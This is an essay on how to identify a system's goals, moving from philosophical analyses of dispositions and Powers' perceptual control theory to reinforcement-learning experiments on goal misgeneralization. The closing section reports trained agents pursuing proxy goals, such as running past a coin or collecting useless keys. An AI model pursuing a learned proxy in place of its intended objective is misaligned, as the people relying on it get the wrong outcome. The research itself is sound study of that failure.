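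Lewis's own proviso is narrower. He relied on intrinsic properties, those that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as the molecular structure of a glass. Slightly simplified, his analysis is:

*x* is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has some intrinsic property *B* such that, if *x* underwent *s* and kept *B* for long enough, *s* and *B* would together cause *x* to give *r*.

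To see how this deals with finks, imagine a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable as soon as anything strikes it. Two counterfactuals are then true together:

- If something struck the glass, it would lose *B*.
- If something struck the glass and it kept *B*, it would break.

It is far-fetched to suppose that this glass would keep *B*, but it would break if it did, so it is fragile on Lewis's analysis. Tugby treats the cat the same way, asking what would happen if a mouse appeared and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties. On this test, neither the salmon nor the frost matters, because both work by changing those properties.

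Lewis's argument for looking at intrinsic properties also applies to the dog. Another glass from the same production line, with no sorcerer watching it, is certainly fragile. The sorcerer's glass is intrinsically no different, so it must be fragile too. Similarly, two dogs that are alike in every respect might paw at identical doors, with frost outside one cave and sunshine outside the other. As long as the weather has not affected either dog, it is hard to believe that they have different goals.

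Antidotes and mimickers are still counterexamples to Lewis's repaired formula. A glass in packing material keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break, and Ehring's bird keeps all its properties and still fails to kill. The cat can likewise go after the cream without losing any of its properties. Lewis's formula requires only that there be *some* property that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response, and the cat has one for cream as well as one for mice. To exclude the cream, we would have to say which property counts, and the natural way to do that is to describe it as the state that makes the cat hunt mice, which is circular. The formula avoids this circularity by not choosing between the two properties, but solving the problem of Scheffler's cat requires that choice.

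Philosophers disagree about how much damage such cases do. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, it is now widely held that the conditional analysis of dispositions is false. *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* (Gundersen 2017) examines why Lewis's version is open to antidotes and mimickers and assesses several defences of it. Sungho Choi defends even the simple analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a glass in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing.

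Choi's strategy has the awkward result that an agent's goal can change when nothing in the agent has changed. If Ehring's bird were trying to kill only where there were no confusing shadows, it could change its goal by flying from one valley to the next. The cyberneticians could hardly accept that, because they called a homing torpedo intrinsically purposeful.

### Which comes first

Even if someone found a proviso that excluded the frost, the shadows and the cream without mentioning goals, Tugby would still ask what makes the counterfactuals true. He compares this to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Does the dog have the goal of getting out because it would leave if the door opened, or would it leave because it has that goal? A reductionist, who wants to explain goals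 in terms of something else, has to say that the goal depends on the counterfactual. Tugby worries that any explanation of why the dog would leave will rely on its goals or intentions again.

The reductionist can explain the counterfactuals without mentioning goals, at least for simple machines, but that is not enough to identify the goal. If the ship turned, the torpedo would turn too, because of its sensors, circuits and rudder, all of which an engineer can describe in purely mechanical terms. The dog's nerves and muscles may explain what it would do in the same way, even if nobody can yet describe them in enough detail. But the cat's nerves and muscles would explain both why it would pounce on a mouse and why it would run to the cream, without showing which was the goal of its crouching. Some cybernetic theorists look for an inner representation of the goal to settle this.

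Tugby takes a different lesson from the debate about dispositions. When the analyses ran into trouble, Martin, George Molnar and others began to treat dispositions as *powers*, real properties that we cannot reduce to anything else. A power is for a particular effect even if that effect never occurs, so salt in a dry jar still has the power to dissolve. Tugby proposes that goal-directedness is a power of complex systems, one that can operate from different starting points and despite disturbances. He keeps plasticity and persistence as features of this power but does not reduce it to them. A system can therefore have a goal that it never reaches. The dog would leave if the door opened because it has such a power, and this counterfactual is a sign of the power.

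Realists disagree about how a power can be for one thing rather than another. Molnar compared this to the way thoughts can be about things, including things that don't exist. Tugby finds Kroll's account in *Teleological Dispositions* (2017) more promising. On that account, to have a disposition is to be in a state directed at an end, so even fragility and solubility involve purpose. If a power needs little complexity to count as goal-directed, most or even all powers might qualify.

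Lewis suspected that Martin had overreacted. He argued that anyone who wants only a better analysis of dispositions should try a less simple conditional analysis before taking on a new theory of everything. A reductionist can say the same to Tugby, who does not claim to have ruled out a successful analysis of goals.

Explaining goals by powers also has difficulties. Tugby is unsure whether powers can account for impossible goals. For centuries people tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using ruler and compass, but this is impossible, so nobody ever had the power to do it. The cat is a problem for the realist too, because while it crouches at the hole it has both the power to catch mice and the power to get cream. The realist can say that only one of these powers is at work in the crouching. That gives the cat a definite goal, but it doesn't explain what makes the power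 at work a power to catch mice rather than a power to catch small animals. The realist may answer that this fact has no further explanation, which a reductionist will regard as giving up.

### Evidence and what it is evidence of

An investigator can use the counterfactuals without settling any of this. Tugby allows that they may be evidence of a goal, just as a high temperature is good evidence of an infection but is not the infection itself. Lewis made a similar point about fragility. The simple analysis fails as a definition but remains true as a rough generalization, because fragile things do mostly break when struck. Interference from things like sorcerers and well-timed plates of salmon is rare, and an investigator who suspects that a frost kept the dog indoors can try again in spring.

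The cream is much less troubling when we treat the cat's response to it as evidence. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely if that hypothesis is true. Write *M* for the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse, *C* for the hypothesis that it is waiting for cream, and *E* for what we observe. The strength of the evidence for *M* over *C* is the ratio

*P*(*E* | *M*) / *P*(*E* | *C*).

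Suppose we put down some cream and the cat runs to it. Nearly any cat would, so the probability of this might be 0.90 if it was after a mouse and 0.99 if it was waiting for cream. The ratio is about 0.9. Scheffler was right that the cat would pursue a mouse or cream, but running to the cream is very weak evidence that it was crouching for cream. Now suppose we seal the hole and the cat walks away. The probability of this might be 0.8 if it was after a mouse and only 0.1 if it was waiting for cream. The ratio is 8, which is fairly good evidence that it was after a mouse.

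This method works only where rival hypotheses predict different behaviour. Wanting a mouse and wanting any small animal lead to different behaviour, though we may need to test with a vole to see the difference. Ehring's bird is a harder case if we remove the second strikes, the meals and every other sign, so that it would behave the same way in every possible trial whether it was trying to kill or to wound. If having a goal is just a matter of how the bird would behave in different circumstances, there is no fact about which it was trying to do. If how it would behave is only evidence of its goal, there may still be such a fact, but no experiment on its behaviour could reveal it.

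## Powers' test for the controlled variable

The engineer William Powers devised a general method for finding out a system's goal. An investigator guesses what the system is holding steady, disturbs it, and checks whether the disturbance has less effect than it would if the system weren't controlling it. The method came from his account of what feedback systems do, which psychologists now call perceptual control theory. That account also offers an answer to the problem of goals that don't exist.

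### Controlling what is sensed

A woman driving in a gusty crosswind constantly moves the steering wheel. Nobody could predict her hand movements without a record of the wind, but her view of the road ahead hardly changes. Powers would say that she is controlling the view. In the computer magazine Byte (1979), he wrote that organisms that act as control systems "control what they sense, not what they do".

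Powers thought psychologists had missed this partly because of a diagram in Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, which he discusses in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978). In the diagram, an arrow labelled "input" enters the device that calculates the error. Psychologists took this input for a stimulus, but it was the reference signal, equivalent to the setting on a thermostat's dial. Engineers drew it coming from outside because the customer sets it. Animals have no such dial, and Powers held that their reference signals come from inside them and that "purpose" is another name for such a signal.

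Powers' best argument for this is an example in *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (1993). A boiler attendant's supervisor has told him to keep the steam pressure at 300 pounds per square inch. His gauge shows only the actual pressure. If the pressure drops because someone in another building has switched on a machine that uses steam, he will never know the cause, but he can still do his job by comparing the reading with the figure he remembers and adjusting the burner according to the difference. The figure of 300 must be in him, because nothing in front of him shows it. In a toilet cistern, by contrast, the reference value is "inside" only in the sense that it depends on how someone has set the float.

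The psychologist Richard Marken describes the whole loop in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. The senses turn some aspect of the surroundings into a perceptual signal, and a comparator finds the difference between this and the reference signal. The difference drives action, which changes what the senses pick up. The aspect may depend on several things at once. In Marken's example, Romeo controls his distance from Juliet, which depends on where both of them are.

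### Keys, planets and flares

If the reference is inside the system, Taylor's objection about missing objects is much easier to answer. The woman whose keys are in a taxi has a reference for seeing them, and the mismatch between that reference and the empty pocket she sees drives her search. Her reference would exist even if someone had melted the keys down. The astronomers who hunted for Vulcan also knew what they expected to see near the sun, although the planet did not exist. The reference also distinguishes a search for keys from a search for a glove, because different sights would end them, even if both began with the same empty pocket.

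The drawback of this answer is that, if systems control only what they sense, the goal of a heat-seeking missile is a state of its own sensor signal, with the hot spot in the middle of its view, and not a hit on an aircraft. A flare would satisfy that goal just as well. So would a small lamp fixed in front of the sensor, and the missile would then fly straight on until it ran out of fuel, with its goal fully achieved. Powers called effects that don't feed back into what a system senses "irrelevant side effects", a term that would oddly include shooting down an aircraft.

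In a 1973 article reprinted in *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) softened this by noting that a system that holds its signal steady also holds something outside it steady, as long as the sensor's properties stay constant. A thermostat with a sound thermometer keeps the room itself at 20 degrees. He also allowed that the controlled variable could be quite abstract, such as a relative size or a probability, if the system can compute it from its sensory input. A missile with good enough sensors could therefore control something much closer to "aircraft ahead".

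Even so, a perfect imitation of an aircraft would produce the same signal. The same problem arises for people. A collector who wants a Vermeer and buys an undetectable forgery hasn't got what she wanted, even if she stays happy with it for the rest of her life. On Powers' account, it is hard to explain how she has failed.

### The loop in numbers

Powers' 1978 paper describes a system and its surroundings with two equations. In a simple linear form, keep *x* and *r* for the controlled variable and its reference value, and write *o* for the system's output, measured from its resting value. Let *d* now measure how far the disturbance would move *x* if the system did nothing. Then

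*o* = *U*(*x* − *r*)

*x* = *r* + *Vo* + *d*.

The first equation describes the system, and *U* is the change in output for each unit of error. The second describes the surroundings, and *V* is the change in *x* for each unit of output. Both hold at the same time, because the driver's hands change her view while her view guides her hands. Solving them together gives

*x* = *r* + *d*/(1 − *UV*)

*Vo* = *d* × *UV*/(1 − *UV*).

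The product *UV* is the *loop gain*, the effect that a change in *x* has on *x* after going once around the loop. It is negative in negative feedback, because the system opposes the change.

Suppose the loop gain is −30 and a disturbance would move an uncontrolled variable by 31 units. The controlled variable moves by 31/31, or 1 unit, because an error of 1 unit produces an output that cancels 30 of the 31 units. With a loop gain of −1, the same disturbance would move the variable by 15.5 units, and with a loop gain of zero, by the full 31.

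A strong control system, such as one that pushes back thirty times as hard as its error, has to correct gradually, because sudden jumps would make it overshoot like the badly damped missile. When Powers calculated the loop step by step, he let the output move only a fraction *K* of the way towards its new value each time. With a loop gain of −30, 31*K* takes the place of the missile's *k*, so the swings grow if *K* is more than 2/31.

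### Holding a cursor still

Powers tested these equations on people. A practised subject held a stick and watched a cursor, a short bar of light that could move up and down a screen. The cursor's position was the sum of the stick's position and a slowly changing random number from a computer. The subject could detect the random number only through its effect on the cursor. A typical run lasted a minute.

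In the first experiment, Powers asked the subject to keep the cursor level with the centre of the screen. The cursor typically strayed by about 2 per cent of the full scale, and the stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. He estimated the loop gain at −30 or stronger. He then asked the subject to choose another position and hold the cursor there, and the results were just as good. The equipment had not changed, so the subject must have set the new reference value.

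The third experiment used a moving reference. The subject made the cursor rise and fall in a slow rhythm. At first there was no disturbance, and the stick moved in the same rhythm. When the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm but the stick moved irregularly. Someone watching only the subject's hand would have concluded that the regular behaviour had stopped.

The disturbance and the stick's position normally had a correlation above 0.99, but the controlled cursor's correlation with either was normally below 0.1, even though the disturbance could reach the subject only through the cursor. Powers' data suggest that this was because the stick's position depended on accumulated error rather than the error at each moment. He reported typical results but not the number of participants, so these are demonstrations more than measurements of human ability. They do show that a variable can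 be central to what someone is doing and yet have almost no correlation with her movements.

### The behavioural illusion

When the loop gain is strongly negative, *UV*/(1 − *UV*) is close to −1, and the output is approximately

*o* = −*d*/*V*.

*U*, which describes how the organism reacts to error, has dropped out. An experimenter who varies the disturbance and records the response will find a regular relationship, and may think she has discovered a law about the organism. Powers called this the *behavioural illusion*, because the relationship mostly reflects *V*, a property of the surroundings.

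His example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When a bug crosses its view, the bird turns its head through almost exactly the same angle. The precision comes from geometry, because turning the head shifts the image on the retina by just as much as an equal movement of the bug, but it looks like a finely calibrated reflex. A bird with a loop gain of −30 turns its head through 96.8 per cent of the bug's angle. A bird that reacts twice as strongly, with a loop gain of −60, turns its head through 98.4 per cent, a difference few experimenters would notice.

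Powers made the same point about rats that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat wants two pellets a minute, and the apparatus delivers one for every 10 presses. The rat will press 20 times a minute. If the experimenter then requires 20 presses per pellet, it will press 40 times a minute, and she may conclude that smaller rewards make rats work harder. But the rat is getting the same amount of food as before, and only the apparatus has changed. If she goes back to 10 presses per pellet and adds one free pellet a minute, the rat will press 10 times a minute, and with two free pellets it will stop. Powers noted that real rats do press faster when each pellet requires more presses, and press less when they get free food. The rate of free food at which they stop pressing is a good measure of the reference value.

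His fourth tracking experiment produced the illusion on purpose. He programmed the computer so that the stick moved the cursor by different amounts in different parts of its range. The subjects' responses now followed a curve, which he had calculated from the program alone. They held the cursor as steadily as before, and most noticed no difference.

### The test

Because responses mostly reveal the surroundings, Powers looked instead for something that stays the same when it would be expected to change. The test goes as follows, with an example from his 1973 article.

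1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling. A soldier is standing at attention, and the guess is that he is controlling the angle of his arm.
2. Choose a disturbance and predict its effect if nothing were controlling the variable. A sideways pull of one kilogram should raise a limp arm by about 30 degrees.
3. Apply the disturbance and compare. The arm moves 1 degree, a thirtieth of the prediction, so something is resisting.
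4. Check that the system is causing the resistance. A soldier whose arm was strapped to his side would have passed the test so far.
5. Check that the system senses the variable. If someone prevents it from doing so, control should fail.
6. If the guess fails at any point, revise it and start again. Otherwise, try related definitions of the variable and keep the one for which the observed change is smallest compared with the prediction.

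The psychologist Philip Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, points out that the test gives stronger evidence against control than for it. A disturbance that has its full predicted effect shows that nothing is controlling the variable, but if the effect is smaller, the investigator still has to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the strap.

When everything is moving at once, the investigator can use statistics instead of a single push. Powers' 1978 paper defines a stability factor

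*S* = 1 − √(*V*exp/*V*obs),

where *V*obs is the variance of the variable as observed, and *V*exp is the variance to expect if the system's actions and the disturbance were unrelated. (These are variances and have nothing to do with the *V* in the loop gain.) Suppose that a subject's stick and the disturbance would each, acting alone, give a cursor a variance of 100. Unrelated variances add, so we expect 200. If the observed variance is only 4, then *S* is 1 − √50, or about −6. A value near zero means no control, and a positive value means that the system is making things worse.

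In the fifth experiment, four cursors moved up and down side by side, each with its own disturbance, and the stick moved all four. The subject chose one to hold still. Powers reports that *S* is typically between −4 and −9 for a controlled cursor. For the others, it was between −1 and +1 on short runs and close to zero on ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard destroyed control, but covering any of the others made no difference.

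In the last experiment, subjects could control something less obvious, such as keeping two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down, or keeping three in a straight line. Powers counted at least sixteen possibilities. The same stick affected all of them all the time, and only the subject determined which one stayed constant.

People can play a version of the test with four coins. In Runkel's account, one player arranges the coins in a pattern and secretly writes it down. The other moves a coin. If this spoils the pattern, the first player corrects it, and if not, she says "no error". The game continues until the second player can make three moves that she will correct and three that she won't. The second player is often sure that the pattern is geometrical when the coins are really in order of date. The method doesn't depend on speech, so an investigator can also use it on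 a rat, a missile or a trained agent.

Sometimes the players end up with different descriptions. In Runkel's example, one says the coins made a Z and the other says they made an N. Four coins at the corners of a square can be joined as either letter, so a move that spoils one will usually spoil the other. If some further move would call for a correction under one description but not the other, the players stopped too soon. Otherwise, Z and N count as two names for one variable under the test, whatever the first player wrote down.

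### Area or perimeter

Marken's *Control of Size* (2014) shows how the choice of disturbance affects what the test can reveal. A rectangle on the screen keeps changing in height, and the player adjusts its width to keep its "size" equal to that of a circle. The player might be controlling the rectangle's area or its perimeter, since "size" could mean either.

Turn the task on its side, so that the computer changes the width and the player sets the height. The rectangle starts at width 2 and height 4, which gives it an area of 8 and a perimeter of 12. The player then has to choose these heights:

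| Width | Height that keeps the area at 8 | Height that keeps the perimeter at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1 |

If the computer changes the width from 2 to 4, a player controlling area and a player controlling perimeter will both choose a height of 2. A thousand such trials would show both area and perimeter to be perfectly stable and give no reason to prefer either, because the test separates two hypotheses only under disturbances for which they predict different responses. One trial at width 3 could distinguish them, and width 1 would be better still, because the two predicted heights differ more there.

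Marken warns that a variable can look well controlled because it is related to the variable that is actually controlled. Suppose the player holds the area at exactly 8 while the width drifts between 2 and 4. The perimeter then stays between 11.3 and 12. If the player had left the height at 4, the perimeter would have risen from 12 to 16. Anyone who tested only the perimeter would conclude that the player was controlling it fairly well. Marken therefore recommends comparing definitions to see which gives the highest stability, but this can only find the best definition someone has thought of.

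### Misreading a volunteer

People usually judge each other's goals by watching, without testing anything. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) investigated how well this works in *Control blindness*. They filmed two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen hooked into one end of a pair of knotted rubber bands. The demonstrator moved his pen about freely. The volunteer had instructions to keep the knot over a dot on the board, which required movements equal and opposite to the demonstrator's. Both pens left lines. Viewers watched the 32-second video and said what they thought the volunteer's instructions were.

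In the first study, about a hundred visitors to university open days watched the video, and none gave the right answer. They suggested that the volunteer was copying the demonstrator, doing the opposite, or drawing a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. The second study was online, and its introduction mentioned that the rubber band had a knot. Of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before, 26 (13 per cent) were right. When the researchers revealed the answer, most people in both studies found it highly believable.

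In the third study, Willett and colleagues told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five in the first group and four in the second answered correctly, so looking in the wrong place does not fully explain the viewers' errors. However, this was one video of one unusual task, and watching two pens draw on a whiteboard strongly encourages people to guess at a picture.

The researchers also built a computer model whose only goal was to keep the knot at a reference position. They gave it the demonstrator's movements, and it reproduced the volunteer's line with a correlation of 0.98. It drew the kangaroos even though it had no reference for them. This is good evidence that the picture was a side effect, but it doesn't rule out the explanation given by viewers who said "do the opposite". A model that mirrored the demonstrator's pen would have drawn nearly the same line,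 because with two matching bands, mirroring the pen and holding the knot still require the same movements.

We know what the volunteer is trying to do here because the researchers gave the instructions. An investigator who didn't know the instructions could use Runkel's method and block part of the volunteer's view with a piece of cardboard. If hiding the demonstrator's hand ruins the volunteer's performance, the volunteer is mirroring the hand, and if hiding the knot ruins it, the volunteer is controlling the knot. The investigator could also give the demonstrator a stiffer band, so that mirroring the hand would no longer keep the knot in place.

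With its reference position exactly on the dot, the model's error was 7 per cent of the possible range. Moving the reference slightly away from the dot gave the best fit, with an error of 3 per cent. Willett and colleagues concluded that the volunteer was looking from an angle and kept the knot where it appeared to cover the dot, though by ruler measurement it was off the dot throughout. They found this explanation only after fitting the model, but it is what Powers would have predicted.

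A program that knows the disturbances can succeed where the viewers failed. In Marken's online demonstration *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, the player's mouse moves three characters around a screen, but the player is steering only one on purpose. Marken says nobody can tell which just by looking. The computer applies a different disturbance to each character and picks the one whose movements have the lowest correlation with its own disturbance. When the player switches to another character, the computer can usually follow.

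### Where the test runs out

Some pairs of variables are much harder to separate than area and perimeter. The temperature of a room and the temperature of the thermostat's sensor rise and fall together until somebody holds a match to the sensor. If no disturbance could separate two variables, the test cannot show which one is being controlled.

Weak control also makes the test harder to interpret. A system with a loop gain of −1 only halves the effect of a disturbance, and friction might reduce it as much. Marken finds it particularly hard to hold the perimeter constant, and he notes that poor control makes it difficult to tell which variable a player is controlling.

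An investigator can also find a real goal and miss the higher-level goal it serves. Suppose the soldier is ordered to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways. Powers suggests finding out why by radioing the pilot to change course. The arm follows, so the soldier is controlling the angle between his arm and the helicopter by continually resetting the reference position of his arm. Powers thought that behaviour had many such levels. The level above a variable explains why someone holds it steady, and the level below explains how. An investigator needs a separate disturbance to test for the goal at each level.

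The test is most seriously limited when applied to systems that fail. Runkel tells experimenters to move their end of the rubber band slowly, because they need to see the controller succeeding. Powers' equations assume that the system settles after a disturbance. The badly damped missile doesn't settle. Its growing swings would make the error larger than if it had not steered at all, so by Powers' measure it would not be controlling its course.

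Scheffler's dog, which paws at a door that never opens, fails in a different way. If a tester pulls it away from the door, it goes back, which shows that it is controlling its distance from the door. To test whether it wants to be outside, the tester would have to open the door on a mild day, let the dog out, then carry it back in and see whether it tries to get out again. The tester could do the same with the woman looking for her keys, by handing them to her to see whether she stops searching, then taking them away to see whether she starts again. Nobody could have handed the astronomers Vulcan, because it doesn't exist. Powers' theory can describe what they were looking for, but we know what it was because they told people, and his test could not have discovered it.

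## What the goal misgeneralization experiments found

Researchers can give a trained agent almost anything, whereas nobody could give the astronomers Vulcan. Most of these agents act in simulated mazes and video games, where an experimenter can move a coin, open a wall or make the prize invisible, and then run the same agent a thousand times. Researchers designed the experiments to find out how training carries over to new situations, but many also work as rough versions of Powers' test. They are only rough versions because the experimenter usually changes the scene before a run instead of disturbing it while the agent is acting.

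### Losing the skill and losing the goal

Suppose the cleaning robot from the first section, which earned a point for every patch of dirt it removed from wooden floors, now has to clean a carpet. Its wheels may sink into the carpet and leave it turning in circles, which is a loss of skill. It may tip over plant pots to make more dirt to remove. That is a fault in the reward function, which gives points for something the developers didn't want. Or it may steer neatly around the furniture but vacuum the dark patches in the carpet's pattern and leave the pale dust, because everything dark on the wooden floors was dirt. Only this last failure is goal misgeneralization, because the robot still steers and vacuums well but aims at the wrong thing.

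The score helps to tell these cases apart. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a badly written reward function gives high scores to unwanted behaviour, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized does poorly even on the reward function it was trained with. The robot with the plant pots scores well, and the one cleaning the pattern would score badly if it were still being scored. The stuck robot would also score badly, but it no longer does anything competently.

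The difference matters for repairing the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of which outcomes are good. Improving the world model should reduce losses of skill. But if the estimate is biased, the same improvement can do harm, because the agent will plan more competently for the wrong outcome.

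### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues call the reward function that trained the agent its *intended objective*, and the one it appears to optimize in the new situation its *behavioural objective*. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a run. Write *τ* for the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in the run. Then

*p*agent(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *p*(*R*), summed over possible reward functions *R*

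*p*device(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *p*(*d*), summed over possible devices *d*.

A device is a rule for choosing actions that is not aimed at anything. Before watching any behavior, the investigator assigns a probability *p*(*R*) to each reward function *R* and a probability *p*(*d*) to each device *d*. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if, in the new situation, its reward is low and *p*agent is on average greater than *p*device.

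This definition assumes that somebody can list the goals an agent might have and say how likely each one is. The comparison shows only that some goal explains the run better than no goal does. To say which goal it is, the investigator has to calculate the probability of each reward function given the run, and the result depends partly on the probabilities she started with. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify how low a "low" reward has to be.

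Langosco and colleagues tested the calculation on scripted movements in a 20 by 20 grid. When the script moved to where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the movements came from an agent. When the script moved at random except where it met a memorized path, the probability was 0.07. Both results are right, but the task was easy because every square was on the list of possible goals and the devices could detect only what was directly in front of them. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and Langosco and colleagues instead chose a likely goal for their trained agents by watching them and reasoning.

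*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that does not require reinforcement learning. Behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if an observer can view it as performing a certain task well there. A system is *capable* of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. The goal has misgeneralized if, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other task and not with the intended one.

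This definition is stricter because it requires capability. If the cleaning robot's sensors cannot detect pale dust, Shah and colleagues would count its behaviour on the carpet as a loss of skill, while Langosco and colleagues could still call it misgeneralization. It is looser, though, about what counts as having a goal. Shah and colleagues ask only for "some non-trivial task on which the model achieves a near-optimal score", and do not require the system to represent a goal or want anything. They also say that several goals may fit, so by their standard Scheffler's cat would have many goals at once.

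### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen and trained on 100,000 different computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

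The agent coped with level layouts it had never seen, but it did not adjust when the coin was moved. To find out whether the coin mattered at all, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if it were invisible. Their agent touched it slightly more often than that, so it may not have been entirely indifferent to the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and their agent scored almost exactly the same whether or not it could see the coin.

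These results make the coin an unlikely goal, but they leave several other goals possible. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end, or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested these two hypotheses by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. As with Marken's rectangle at width 3, the change could distinguish the hypotheses because they predicted different behaviour.

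The training method also produces a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and in 950 images from various stages of the game, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on the estimate. If the agent had been acting on these estimates, it should have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing through it.

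"Moving right" is therefore the best description so far, but "getting away from the start" also fits, because the character always starts at the left. A level that began in the middle or ran from right to left would distinguish the two.

A small change in training altered the result. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often, and further variety strengthened the effect. Shah and colleagues trained their agent with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it then collected coins throughout the level.

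### Cheese, keys and chests

In the next experiment, a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It found its way through new mazes, so it was compensating for changes in the walls. But the mazes had only one route between any two places, so the experiment could not show whether the mouse would find another way to the corner if the first were blocked, which is the simplest test of persistence.

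Varying the position of the cheese helped less than one might expect. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in the corner, which they enlarged in steps. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the exact corner.

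In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so location was no longer a clue. In the test it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs. It is harder to say that anything went wrong here, because the reward function had never scored either object and "reach yellow things" fits the training as well as "reach lines". Langosco and colleagues therefore call this misgeneralization only if the designer had wanted lines.

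In the last of these experiments, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. When the test reversed that ratio, the agent went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes the row of collected keys displayed at the top of the screen misled it, much as the flare misled the missile, and the agent spent the rest of the run trying to reach those pictures.

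Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as trying to collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests. They need to mention the chests because the agent did open them, and this qualification shows how loosely the goal of collecting keys fits the agent's behavior. The test changed only the ratio of keys to chests. An experimenter could have tested whether the agent valued keys apart from chests by removing the chests, or by offering a key and a chest at equal distances when the agent already had a key.

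In each of these cases, an easier target was correlated with the intended one during training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such a proxy if its features are simpler to detect or if they encounter it more often, as one agent encountered keys more often than it opened chests. Misgeneralization also requires enough variety in training for agents to learn skills that work in new environments instead of memorizing sequences of moves, but neither condition guarantees that it will happen.

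### Shields, trees and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues added a case in which the experimenters don't rearrange the environment after training. An agent in a grid earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. One agent trained on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

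The behaviour of the agent trained on short runs fell between wanting shields for their own sake and wanting them only as protection. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long runs, but fewer shields than one would expect if it always preferred them. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps, which had met situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on runs of 200.

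In a similar world, an agent that was still learning earned points by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. At first it was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping raised its score. As it became skilled, it changed its own situation by clearing nearly all the trees, and it earned almost nothing for a long time, until further training taught it to leave some standing.

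Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to produce misgeneralization, so the results are little evidence of how common it is. They found another case in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost points for mistakes. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. It adjusted to obstacles and to its partner's new route, but not to its falling score. When the experimenters instead turned its view of the world upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck.

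### Why the agent chose yellow

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that the agent in the yellow gem experiment often could not see the red line it appeared to turn down. The program shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels before passing it to the agent, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. This weakens the experiment's apparent evidence that agents care more about colour than shape.

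They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with clearly visible objects and no dead ends, and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Training each agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. A competent agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for one moving at random, so they could measure loss of skill separately from preference. They found that an agent heading for a yellow line would step on an invisible object by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80 per cent of runs as a full preference for it.

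First they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as before, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, and most remained as skilful as ever. Someone who tested only one agent might have reported a preference for colour or for shape, depending on the seed.

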